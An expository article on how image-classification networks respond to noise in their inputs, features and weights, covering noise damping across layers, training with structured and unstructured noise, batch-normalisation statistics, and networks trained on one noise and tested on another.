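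Arora and colleagues found evidence of this in VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 92.45%. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time, with a norm 10% of that input's, and found that the relative error shrank rapidly in the later layers. They also measured each layer's "cushion", which is one divided by the square root of its noise sensitivity, and found that training had increased it greatly, especially from the eighth layer on.

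A further comparison used two AlexNets that fitted their training sets perfectly, one with correct labels and the other with randomly shuffled labels. The network trained on correct labels had larger cushions. This suggests that layers align with the signal when there are real regularities to learn, and that fitting the training set is not enough to align them.

This explanation of accuracy under noise has limits. Noise of 10% is fairly mild. For a mid-grey image, it means σ = 0.05, half the strength at which a standard ResNet-50 fails on half of its ImageNet test images. The matrix calculation also assumes that the noise leaves most ReLUs in the same state, on or off, which is reasonable only for weak noise. Structured noise that lay within the layer's ten strong directions would not be damped.

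Damping isn't a dependable sign of a good classifier either. In *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) built measures of test error from a similar quantity, with the division by h included. They were scored on a competition's four hidden tasks, where a higher score means that a measure is more informative about the networks' test errors. The best version scored between 7.8 and 9.6 on three tasks but only 0.67 on the other.

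### When noise grows with depth

Other work appears to show the opposite. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) followed a curved path of inputs through networks with random weights. They proved that, if the weights are large enough, the path's expected length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They concluded that a disturbance at one layer grows exponentially with the number of layers after it.

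A rough calculation shows how large the weights of a ReLU network must be for a small disturbance to grow. Suppose a layer has k inputs and random weights with variance s/k. On average, the weights multiply the disturbance's squared length by s, and the ReLUs then remove about half of the result. The length therefore changes by a factor of √(s/2) per layer. With s = 4, it grows 1.41-fold per layer and 32-fold over ten layers. With s = 2, a common starting value for training, it stays about the same. Raghu and colleagues saw no exponential growth in a CIFAR-10 convolutional network that started at s = 2. Training enlarged its weights enough for such growth, although its pooling layers still shortened the path. In a similar network with batch normalisation, the normalisation layers shortened it too.

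But these are absolute lengths. In a random ReLU network without bias terms, each layer also multiplies the signal's length by √(s/2), so the ratio of weak noise to signal stays the same. Arora and colleagues measured that ratio, which is more useful for classification than the absolute length of the noise. The two findings are compatible because noise can grow from layer to layer while the signal grows faster.

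Raghu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 when they added noise to the weights of one layer at a time. At a magnitude of 0.25, noise in the first layer's weights lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points, while the same noise in the fifth layer lowered it by about 2. They attribute the difference to the greater depth remaining after the first layer.

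This experiment is weaker evidence about noisy images or features than it seems. A convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, so a change to the filter's weights produces related errors all over the image. Later layers can cancel independent noise by averaging over positions, but they can't cancel these related errors that way.

Noise added to intermediate features also lowers accuracy more when it is added at an earlier layer. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, studied small fully connected networks, in which every value in one layer feeds into every value in the next. The networks classify MNIST digits, and most have only 20 neurons (units that each compute one value) per hidden layer. Each neuron passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1.

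The paper gives noise strength as an intensity D, where the variance is 2D. In a network with one hidden layer, noise added after the sigmoid had almost no effect on accuracy up to about D = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.14. At D = 1, accuracy fell from about 94% to 31.6%. This is still three times what guessing would give, which is perhaps surprising because the standard deviation of 1.41 is larger than the neuron's whole range. Noise proportional to each neuron's output did less harm, as expected when no output exceeds 1, and accuracy at D = 1 was 47.8%.

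In networks with several hidden layers, noise in an earlier layer lowered accuracy more. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weight matrices that the noise passes through afterward. Each matrix multiplies the variance of independent noise by the number of inputs times the mean squared weight. In a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, these factors were 13.3, 17.0 and 23.8. The variance of noise from the first hidden layer is multiplied by all three factors, while the variance of noise from the last is multiplied only by 23.8.

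This can't be the whole explanation. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so it reduces the variance of weak noise at least sixteenfold. That is enough to roughly cancel the factors of 13.3 and 17.0, so noise from the first hidden layer should arrive no stronger than noise from the last. But those factors apply only to independent noise, and neurons share their noise after the first mixing. The calculation also leaves out the signal, which the sigmoids compress too.

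Sigmoids protected the networks from noise added before them, with accuracy much higher than when noise of the same intensity was added after them. The comparison somewhat overstates this protection, because the weighted sums entering a sigmoid can range well beyond 0 to 1, which makes the same noise smaller relative to them. ReLUs offer less protection because they have a slope of 1 for positive values and no upper limit.

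Maksimov and colleagues could also reduce the noise by replacing each neuron with three copies and averaging their outputs. They call this pooling, but it differs from pooling in a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions. The three copies have the same signal and independent noise, so averaging them preserves the signal, though it makes the network larger. Averaging neighbouring positions loses detail because they contain different parts of the image.

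Width probably accounts for much of the contrast with VGG-19. A layer with 20 inputs can reduce relative noise by a factor of √20 ≈ 4.5 at most, and only if its stable rank is 1. The 1,000-input layer in the worked case above, with a stable rank of 10, reduced it by a factor of 10. Maksimov and colleagues also found that wider networks tolerated more noise. With 350, 250 and 200 neurons in the hidden layers, the variance factors fell to 8.9, 5.1 and 6.8.

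### Accuracy with noise inside convolutional networks

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the accuracy of larger convolutional networks with noise added to the image, the features or the weights. They studied random noise as a defence against adversarial perturbations, but ran many of their tests on unattacked images.

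As noise in the image increased, accuracy followed the familiar pattern of barely changing at first and then falling steeply. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.56% on clean images. Uniform noise of up to ±0.03 lowered this to 92.59%, ±0.07 to 85.2% and ±0.1 to 70.67%. Uniform noise of ±0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so on these small images, noise that looks moderate lowers accuracy by about 23 points.

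Dziedzic and Krishnan report a threshold for noise inside the network, close to the standard deviation of the values being disturbed. Above this threshold, a network performs reasonably only if it was trained with such noise. This makes sense because the noise in each value is then as large as the differences between values that carry the information. The threshold is only approximate, since a wide and well-aligned layer can recover a signal from noisier values than a narrow one can.

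Weights reach the threshold at a lower noise strength than features do. Their standard deviations are about ten times smaller in these networks. When Dziedzic and Krishnan added Gaussian noise to the weights of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a strength of 0.01 had a negligible effect on clean accuracy. At 0.02, noise added only at test time lowered accuracy to the level of random guessing. Training with the noise restored the accuracy.

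Doubling the noise may have such a large effect partly because every layer adds fresh noise. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. Suppose each adds noise with 30% of the signal's length and none of them dampens the noise from earlier layers. The signal then makes up 1/1.09¹³, or 33%, of the squared length of the final features. If each layer adds 60% instead, the share is 1/1.36¹³, or less than 2%. Real layers do dampen some noise, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a small increase in noise strength can make a working network useless.

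In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues insert a noise layer before every convolutional layer, during both training and testing. They usually use noise with σ = 0.2 for the image and 0.1 for the intermediate features. Their method, Random Self-Ensemble, runs the network several times on each test image with new noise (about ten runs are enough), adds up the class probabilities and chooses the class with the highest total.

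They also added the noise layers to a VGG-16 that had not been trained with them. Its accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was about 20%, compared with about 92% for the same design without noise. A VGG-16 trained with the same noise kept most of its accuracy on the same images, which is clear evidence that training matters.

The 20% was measured with the network's probabilities added up over repeated runs. This should have helped a lot if the noise had only scattered the answers around the right one. Repetition can't remove an error that is the same in every run, such as the rise that ReLUs produce from noise or the mismatch with stored normalisation statistics. Such errors probably cause a large part of the damage. A network that trains with the noise can adjust its weights and statistics to these errors.

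In Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments, Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise (which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise) were equally effective in the noise layers. This may be because a filter adds up dozens or thousands of independent random numbers, and such a sum follows nearly the same bell curve whatever distribution the numbers come from, as long as their variance is the same. This explanation wouldn't apply to structured noise, whose values are not independent.

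Parametric noise injection learns the strength of the noise during training. The version Dziedzic and Krishnan tested adds noise to the weights, with a learned factor that scales the noise from a starting level based on the weights' standard deviation. The method combines this with adversarial training. When Dziedzic and Krishnan tried to learn the strengths in Random Self-Ensemble similarly, training usually made the noise too weak and the network much less robust. This isn't surprising, since turning the noise down is the easiest way to lower the training loss. They had to set the strengths by hand, with separate values for the image and the inner layers.

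### Training for noisy hardware

Analog hardware carries out a network's calculations with physical components, such as lasers or memristors (electronic parts with an adjustable resistance), instead of digital arithmetic. It can be fast and energy-efficient, but its components add unwanted noise to the values they compute.

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, simulated the training of networks with internal noise. They took the types of noise from an optical experiment but varied their strengths. One of their networks was a fully connected digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons. They trained copies of it with different amounts of noise in the hidden layer and tested each copy over a range of noise levels.

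A network trained with independent noise at D = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.45, tolerated noise better than one trained without it. When the noise was turned off, its accuracy was about the same, close to 90%. At D = 0.5 the noise was too strong for the network to learn properly. Accuracy stopped at about 35% in training and reached only about 60% when the noise was reduced for testing.

When noise was equal across all the hidden neurons, the network trained without it lost much of its accuracy, but networks trained with it became almost completely insensitive to it, even when it was stronger than in training.

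The filter arithmetic suggests how this is possible. Shared noise of size c changes each class score by c times the sum of the weights leading to that score. If the sums are equal for all ten classes, every score moves by the same amount and the highest stays the highest, however strong the noise is. Making the sums equal imposes only nine constraints on 200 weights, leaving the network nearly all its freedom to classify digits.

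Training can improve the ratio of signal to independent noise, but it can't eliminate the noise's effect on the gap between two class scores. That gap fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the difference between the classes' weight vectors, which is zero only if the network gives both classes the same score.

Shared noise, which multiplies all hidden values by the same random factor, had the least effect overall, and training with it hardly helped. This noise scales all class scores together, so their order changes only if the factor is negative. At D = 0.5, the factor is negative in about 16% of draws.

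These results come from simulations of a very small network. They show that training can make a network completely insensitive to a disturbance that occupies few directions, and that this insensitivity can extend to stronger versions of the same disturbance. The network may still be affected by disturbances in other directions.

### Internal noise with the structure of a blur

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested that kind of learning in a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. They wondered whether the structure of noise in the brain might make it useful. Their network classified small greyscale images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST data set.

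In one experiment, researchers first trained a network normally. They then altered the training images, for example with motion blur, and calculated the covariance matrix of the resulting changes in the second convolutional layer's outputs. They froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones on unaltered images, adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the second layer's outputs. The later layers received no feature maps from altered images during this retraining.

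For comparison, Preble and colleagues retrained other copies with unstructured noise. In one version, each feature kept its own variance but varied independently of the others. In another, all features had the same variance. All versions had the same average variance per feature, so the noise differed only in how it was distributed.

On images with fairly strong motion blur (severity 4 of 5), the network with fully structured noise had an accuracy of 64%, compared with 30% for the network without noise and 29% for both kinds of unstructured noise. One of the unstructured kinds had the same variance in each feature as the structured noise but was independent across features. It did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of the structured noise came from the correlations between features.

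This agrees with the example of shared noise in the digit classifier. Blur shifts features together along particular directions, and adding noise along those directions during training tends to make the later layers less sensitive to them. Independent noise with the same total variance spreads over thousands of directions, so very little of it falls along the ones that blur affects.

Raising the average noise variance from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered accuracy from 70% to 64% on images with blur of severity 3. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. The best place to add noise was always a convolutional layer rather than a fully connected one. None of the versions helped with elastic distortion, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber.

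For most alterations, such as blur or snow, noise modelled on a different alteration helped little or not at all. Unstructured noise gave some protection against Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow, which also scatter changes across the image, but little or none against the other alterations.

The protection from retraining carried over much better to adversarial perturbations. Noise modelled on one attack that uses the network's weights worked about equally well against others of that type. Noise modelled on the features of images with Gaussian noise worked comparably well, and against one strong attack it gave an accuracy of 33%, compared with 25% for noise modelled on the attack itself. Overlapping filters give Gaussian pixel noise a structure by the second convolutional layer, and retraining with noise of that structure protected the network better against strong attacks than retraining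 with noise spread evenly over the features.

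## What a network learns when it is trained with noise

Preble and colleagues made a network less sensitive to blur by training it with noise that varied along the same directions as blur. For weak noise, we can show mathematically why training affects each direction separately.

### The penalty from weak noise

Suppose we train a network to bring its output f(x) close to a target y, using the squared error ‖f(x) − y‖² as the loss, and add new noise δ to the input x at every step. The noise has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If δ is small, the output changes by about Jδ, where J is the network's derivative with respect to its input, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel value. The loss becomes

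‖f(x) + Jδ − y‖² = ‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y)·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖².

Averaged over the noise, the middle term is zero because δ has mean zero. The last term averages tr(JΣJᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Training with noise therefore minimises

‖f(x) − y‖² + tr(JΣJᵀ).

Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … along which the noise is uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …. Written in these directions, the penalty is

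λ₁‖Jv₁‖² + λ₂‖Jv₂‖² + …,

where ‖Jvᵢ‖ is the network's sensitivity to a small step along vᵢ. If the noise doesn't vary along some direction, its λ is zero, and the penalty puts no pressure on the network's sensitivity there.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that if the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance σ² in every input, the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way of keeping a fitted function smooth. For f(x) = w·x + b, which has a flat boundary, the penalty is σ²‖w‖². The distance from an image x to that boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so if training shortens w without changing the outputs much, the boundary moves away from the images.

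The derivation above treats the network as linear over the range of the noise. A more exact expansion adds another term, the current error f(x) − y times the curvature of f. This term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it hardly matters at the end of training. The best possible f(x) is the average target for inputs like x, up to a correction of order σ², so the errors average out almost to zero. This argument requires a flexible network and plenty of data.

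Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) derived the penalty for noise with any covariance matrix Σ in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*. They trained networks to recognise imagined digits from brain recordings, using real traces of eye movements and heartbeats as noise. They also derived the penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For two classes, this penalty is ½p(1 − p) gΣgᵀ, where p is the probability of one class and g is the derivative of the difference between the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so weak noise affects training mainly through images near the decision boundary.

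If noise is added at every layer, the penalty is a sum over layers, as *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) shows for the squared error. Each layer contributes its noise variance times the squared derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's values. A network can shrink this term without getting any better at filtering out noise. If the earlier layers double the values they pass on and the next layer halves its weights, the output is unchanged but the penalty for noise between them falls to a quarter. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues saw this in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023) when they injected noise only in front of a deeper layer. Training made the weights before that layer very large, so the noise was small compared with the values it was added to.

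### Two features and one noise

A small example shows how protecting a network against one kind of noise can increase the damage from another. Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, that both equal the label y, which is +1 or −1. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so any weights that add up to 1 reproduce the label exactly. Ordinary training that starts from zero ends at the smallest such weights, (½, ½).

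Training with noise of variance s² on feature 1 adds a penalty of s²w₁², so the only weights with zero loss are (0, 1). If training lasts long enough, the network learns to ignore feature 1 completely, however small s² is.

At test time, noise of variance t² appears on feature 2 instead. It adds t²w₂² to the expected squared error, which is t²/4 for the original weights and t² for the new ones. Learning to ignore the training noise has therefore quadrupled the squared error that the test noise adds. The rate of wrong classifications can rise by an even larger factor. If the noise is Gaussian and t = 1, the output has the wrong sign in 2.3% of cases with the original weights and 15.9% with the new ones. At t = 0.5, the rates are 0.003% and 2.3%.

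Training with noise on both features avoids the problem. The best weights are then inversely proportional to the noise variances, so equal noise leads to equal weights, and a feature with four times the noise variance of the other gets a quarter of the other's weight.

The example exaggerates the danger in two ways. Its features are perfect substitutes, so the network loses nothing on clean inputs by dropping one. In photographs, one feature rarely contains all the information in another, so training would reduce the network's reliance on a feature without eliminating it. The example's output is also a fixed weighted sum, whereas a nonlinear network trained with both kinds of noise could rely on whichever feature appeared undamaged in each image.

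Most importantly, each noise in the example affects a different feature, whereas different noises in an image may affect the same features. Gaussian and uniform noise of equal σ have the same covariance matrix, so the weak-noise penalty is identical for both, and training with either should protect equally well against both. The example is more relevant to noises that perturb images in different directions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports such a trade-off for CIFAR-10 networks: training with Gaussian noise helped against fine-grained corruptions and hurt against coarse ones.

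### Why strong noise needs its own rule

The covariance matrix can't explain why the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise. Both noises change each pixel independently, so their covariance matrices have much the same form. But the penalty describes only small changes with mean zero, and salt-and-pepper noise makes large changes whose mean isn't zero. It can make a dark pixel much brighter but only slightly darker. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) derives penalties on sensitivity and curvature from a similar expansion for impulse noise, but such an expansion is unreliable when a pixel jumps from 0.1 to 1.

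When noise is strong, the best way to recover the signal depends on the whole distribution of the noise. If noise has turned 10% of the pixels white and 10% black in a uniform patch of brightness 0.1, the average brightness is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18, almost twice the true value. The median, the middle value when the pixels are sorted, is still 0.1.

The median is a worse choice for mild noise with mean zero. With Gaussian noise, its typical error is about 25% larger than that of the average. With uniform noise, it is about 70% larger. An even better estimate for uniform noise is the midpoint between the brightest and darkest pixels, because no pixel can lie further than w from the truth. These are the results for a patch of 7×7 pixels with a true brightness of 0.1:

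| Estimate of the brightness | Typical error, uniform noise of ±0.1 | Result with 20% salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.008 | 0.18 on average |
| Median | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Midpoint of brightest and darkest | 0.003 | 0.50 in 99% of patches |

The rule that works best for uniform noise, taking the midpoint between the darkest and brightest pixels, is useless for salt-and-pepper noise, because one black and one white pixel put the midpoint at 0.5 whatever the other pixels are.

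A network can approximate these estimates without computing them exactly. The larger of two values a and b is a + ReLU(b − a), so a few layers can sort pixels by brightness. Which estimate training favors depends on the noise. In a patch with salt-and-pepper noise, every undamaged pixel has exactly the right value, so a network that has learned to reject the black and white pixels gains nothing by averaging the rest. Uniform noise leaves no such pixels to reject, and a network that relies on a few pixels takes in nearly all of their noise. This is a plausible explanation for the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that their network worked this way.

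A rule that discards fully black and white pixels and averages the others would handle both kinds of noise. One network could therefore cope with both, and the specialisation comes from what reduces error on the training images.

The best rule also depends on how strong the noise is. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would push many pixels of the dark patch below zero. Clipping raises them to zero, so the average rises to about 0.18, as it did with salt-and-pepper noise, while the median stays at 0.1. A network trained only on mild Gaussian noise could learn to average and still fail on strong Gaussian noise.

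### Shifted means and variances

Unfamiliar noise also causes errors through batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses. During training, each normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. At test time, it instead uses averages stored during training, which don't match the features of noisy images.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from this mismatch. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, they left every weight alone and estimated the statistics afresh from unlabelled test images with the same corruption and severity. When only a few images are available, they mix the new estimate with the stored one. The mean, for instance, becomes

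(N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n),

where n is the number of test images and N sets how much the stored value counts.

For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the results were:

| Test images used | mCE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| 1 | 71.4% | not given |
| 8 | 65.0% | 48.6% |
| All 50,000 | 62.2% | 50.7% |

A single image helps because each feature map contains many positions that all count towards the mean and variance. The gains nearly levelled off after 32 images. Without the stored statistics in the mixture, the adapted network needed about eight images just to match the unadapted one. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) describes how small batches of microscope images of cells also give noisy and biased estimates.

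In Schneider and colleagues' results, corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points from 76.1% on clean images, and new means and variances restore 11.5 of those points, or slightly less than a third. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that differences in means and variances mostly explain the loss. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found a similar improvement in accuracy.

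Training with noise and updating the network's statistics help in partly different ways. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against noise designed to fool it. That network had 50.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and adapting its statistics raised this to 58.0%. Noise training includes noisy images in the stored averages, but an average over clean and noisy images won't exactly fit either group, and it won't fit foggy images at all.

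The method works only if the test images share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, adaptation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because ImageNet networks misclassify them, the error rate stayed above 99%. Adaptation also did not improve a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made a larger one slightly worse.

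Removing batch normalisation doesn't fully solve the problem either. ResNet-50s built with two alternatives to it had mCEs of 72.0% and 72.4%, better than the standard network's 76.7% but much worse than the adapted one's 62.2%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these networks are affected by the same shift, but that it is harder to correct because it isn't confined to a few stored numbers.

Batch normalisation may still affect how suddenly a network fails. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compares matched networks with and without it on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The normalised networks often stayed accurate until the noise variance passed a moderate threshold, then lost accuracy sharply, while the others declined more gradually. The difference was especially clear on the digits, both with independent pixel noise and with noise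 that shifts whole rows or columns. Stored statistics could contribute to this threshold, but the comparison doesn't isolate them from the other effects of normalisation.

### Which filters noise disturbs

Training with noise can change a network's filters, which new statistics leave as they are. Some filters need more change than others. In *DeepCorrect*, Borkar and Karam (2017) gave images with Gaussian noise to an AlexNet trained on clean images. Noise with σ from about 0.04 to 0.39 lowered its average accuracy from 56.9% to 23.8%. They then replaced the output of one filter at a time with its output on the clean image, and ranked the filters by how much accuracy this restored. Correcting the top-ranked half of the filters in any single layer restored much of the lost accuracy.

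In the first layer, the filters that noise harmed most were a mix of edge detectors and filters for blobs of particular colours. Blur mainly harmed edge detectors, as expected, since it removes edges but leaves broad areas of colour intact.

Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, found more overlap between the filters affected by noise and by blur. They ranked filters by how much their outputs changed, whether or not this affected the network's answer, and compared the top quarter of the first layer for each distortion. The two lists shared 6 of 8 filters in one network and 19 of 24 in another, compared with about 2 and 6 expected by chance. The researchers therefore suggest that retraining these filters on one distortion might protect against the other.

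A network trained on noisy images doesn't necessarily learn to handle blurred ones. Noise adds false edges to a filter's output and blur removes real ones, so the same filter may need opposite changes to handle each. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) reports that a network retrained on noisy images did poorly on blurred ones, and vice versa.

Bianchi and colleagues also retrained only the most affected quarter of the filters in selected layers. This gave higher accuracy than retraining all of them when noisy training images were scarce and the noise was moderate. Retraining all of them worked better when there were more images or the noise was strong. Adapting to strong noise apparently requires changing more than the most affected filters.

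Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the early layers in *Suppress and Diversify*. They divided the change in each feature of a ResNet-18 by the change in the image, and called a feature robust if this ratio stayed below a threshold. The share of robust features fell steadily with depth for both Gaussian noise and fog. This is compatible with the damping that Arora and colleagues measured in VGG-19, because the ratio doesn't compare a feature's change with the feature's clean value.

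In a more informative experiment, Yang and colleagues kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the first stage's filters, set the others to zero and trained a new output layer on clean images. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was much narrower with the stable half. Stable early filters evidently help the later layers. They then built a training method that keeps the stable filters and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of them. The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 72.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%.

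### What noise training does to the filters

*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) compares first-layer filters before and after retraining on images with Gaussian noise, and finds that the retrained filters let through a narrower range of spatial frequencies. A low frequency is a gradual change in brightness across the image, and a high frequency is fine detail such as the texture of fur.

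Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues confirmed in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) that the surviving frequencies are mainly low. This is expected because Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, while photographs have most of their energy at low ones, so the signal-to-noise ratio is worst in the fine detail.

The detail was useful, however. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise classified 94.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.2% for one trained without noise. It also did badly on images with the low frequencies removed, while the ordinary network could still use the high frequencies that remained.

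Gontijo Lopes and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy on clean images by adding noise only to a randomly placed square in each training image. With the same network design, clean accuracy rose to 96.6%, and the network made fewer errors on corrupted images than when noise covered the whole training image. Its first layer kept filters for fine detail, but its answers were still fairly insensitive to high-frequency noise. Because each training image had both clean and noisy regions, the network could presumably learn to use detail where it was reliable and discount it elsewhere, which a fixed low-pass filter can't do.

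The result also held for object detection, in which a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Training with noise over the whole picture lowered the average precision on clean images from 33.2% to 29.3%, while training with noisy squares raised it to 34.2%. On images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, the networks trained in these two ways both scored 26.1%, compared with 11.6% for the network trained without noise.

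### Units that switch off

Deeper in the network, some units seem to stop responding. Dodge and Karam retrained one copy of VGG16 with Gaussian noise on half of the images in every batch, at strengths up to σ = 0.39, and another copy with blur. To see what a unit in a late convolutional layer had learned to detect, they started from an image of random pixels and repeatedly changed it to increase the unit's output. Some units produced the same kind of picture before and after retraining, and others produced a different kind. For a third group, they found no image that raised the output, which they took as a sign that retraining had turned these units off.

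Some of the units that looked dead might instead respond normally to photographs. The search starts from an image of random pixels, and a unit trained with noise should not respond to such an image. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for the starting image, its derivative is usually zero too, so the search has no direction to follow.

Bricken and colleagues suggest why noise training produces such silent units. A ReLU shifts zero-mean noise upward on average, and this shift is almost fifty times smaller when the clean value is two noise levels below zero than when it is zero. Training can lower the clean value by giving a unit a negative bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, so that the unit stays off unless its preferred pattern is clearly present.

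They found these biases in networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. They gave the networks noisy CIFAR-10 images and trained them to reconstruct either the clean images or compressed descriptions of them. As the noise grew stronger, fewer units responded to each image. Penalising the derivatives directly, based on the weak-noise formula, did not have this effect, so the formula leaves out part of what noise training does.

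For classification, training with noise left fewer units active without lowering accuracy. In a network that received compressed descriptions of the images, training with noise of σ = 0.3 reduced the share of active units from 66% to 45%. Once the noise was removed, accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 93.4% for training without noise.

A convolutional network did much worse. Bricken and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with very strong pixel noise (σ = 1.5 or more), then phased the noise out and continued training for 2,000 passes through clean images. The network again classified its training images perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was about 62%, compared with 82% for an AlexNet trained without the noise. Many units had stopped activating, but keeping more of them active didn't restore the accuracy. Bricken and colleagues suspect the convolutional layers but did not establish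 the cause.

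## Networks trained on one noise and tested on another

If training with noise fits a network to that particular noise, the network may still fail on other kinds. Geirhos and colleagues checked this directly in 2018 by training several networks of the same design on different distortions and testing each one on all of them. Their results are the best-known evidence that networks learn to handle only the distortions in their training images.

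### One network per distortion

They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and bottle, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. This kept about a fifth of the training images. They then trained nine ResNet-50s from scratch, one on ordinary colour pictures and each of the others on pictures altered in a single way, such as greyscale, blurred, rotated or noisy pictures.

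Before uniform or salt-and-pepper noise was added, the pictures were converted to greyscale and their contrast was reduced to 30%, which put every clean pixel value between 0.35 and 0.65. The uniform noise went up to ±0.9, and the salt-and-pepper noise affected up to 95% of the pixels. Each training image received a noise strength chosen at random from the eight used in the tests, one of which was zero.

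The specialised networks did much better than people on the distortions they were trained on, although there were no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. Compared with training on colour pictures, specialised training helped slightly on a few other distortions and did harm on others. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise was close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

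This second failure occurred even though the network trained on uniform noise had seen many black and white pixels. At ±0.9, clipping turns 44.4% of pixels fully black or white. The remaining pixels are noisy too, so the network never had to learn to rely on undamaged ones.

Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks on uniform noise and one other distortion in equal parts. These networks did better on both, and on a few distortions they had not seen. However, they had trained for 200 passes through the images instead of 100. A network trained for 200 passes on uniform noise alone also improved, so the longer training may explain most of the gain.

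Finally, they trained two networks, each on every distortion except one of the two noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight distortions they were trained on, so a single ResNet-50 has enough capacity to handle many distortions at once. On the noise left out, accuracy was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Training on varied distortions did not prepare the networks for an unfamiliar noise, even when those distortions included a noise that people see as similar.

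### People, and networks that always answer "bottle"

The human results come from twelve experiments with a total of 82,880 trials. An observer saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. Most experiments had only five or six observers.

Geirhos and colleagues compared human observers with three standard networks that had not trained on the distortions. People were more accurate on nearly all of the distortions. The difference was small for low contrast and larger for uniform noise and blur.

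An earlier version of the work gives exact figures for uniform noise. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, report these accuracies on greyscale pictures at 30% contrast:

| | No noise | Uniform noise of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

The low contrast makes this noise much more harmful than its width suggests. Dividing its standard deviation of 0.058 by the contrast of 0.3 gives 0.19, so the ratio of noise to signal is about the same as for σ = 0.19 on a full-contrast picture, which is close to the middle severity of ImageNet-C.

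Neither comparison between the networks and people is quite fair. The standard networks had seen almost no noise, while the specialised networks had trained on exactly the noise used in the test. The human observers had about ten minutes of practice and a lifetime of seeing things in rain and poor light.

Under strong noise, the standard networks gave the same answer for almost every picture. With uniform noise of ±0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet nearly always answered "bottle". ResNet-152 did the same under strong uniform noise, but tended to answer "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which shifts the waves that make up a picture. These answers were not simply the most common categories in the training data.

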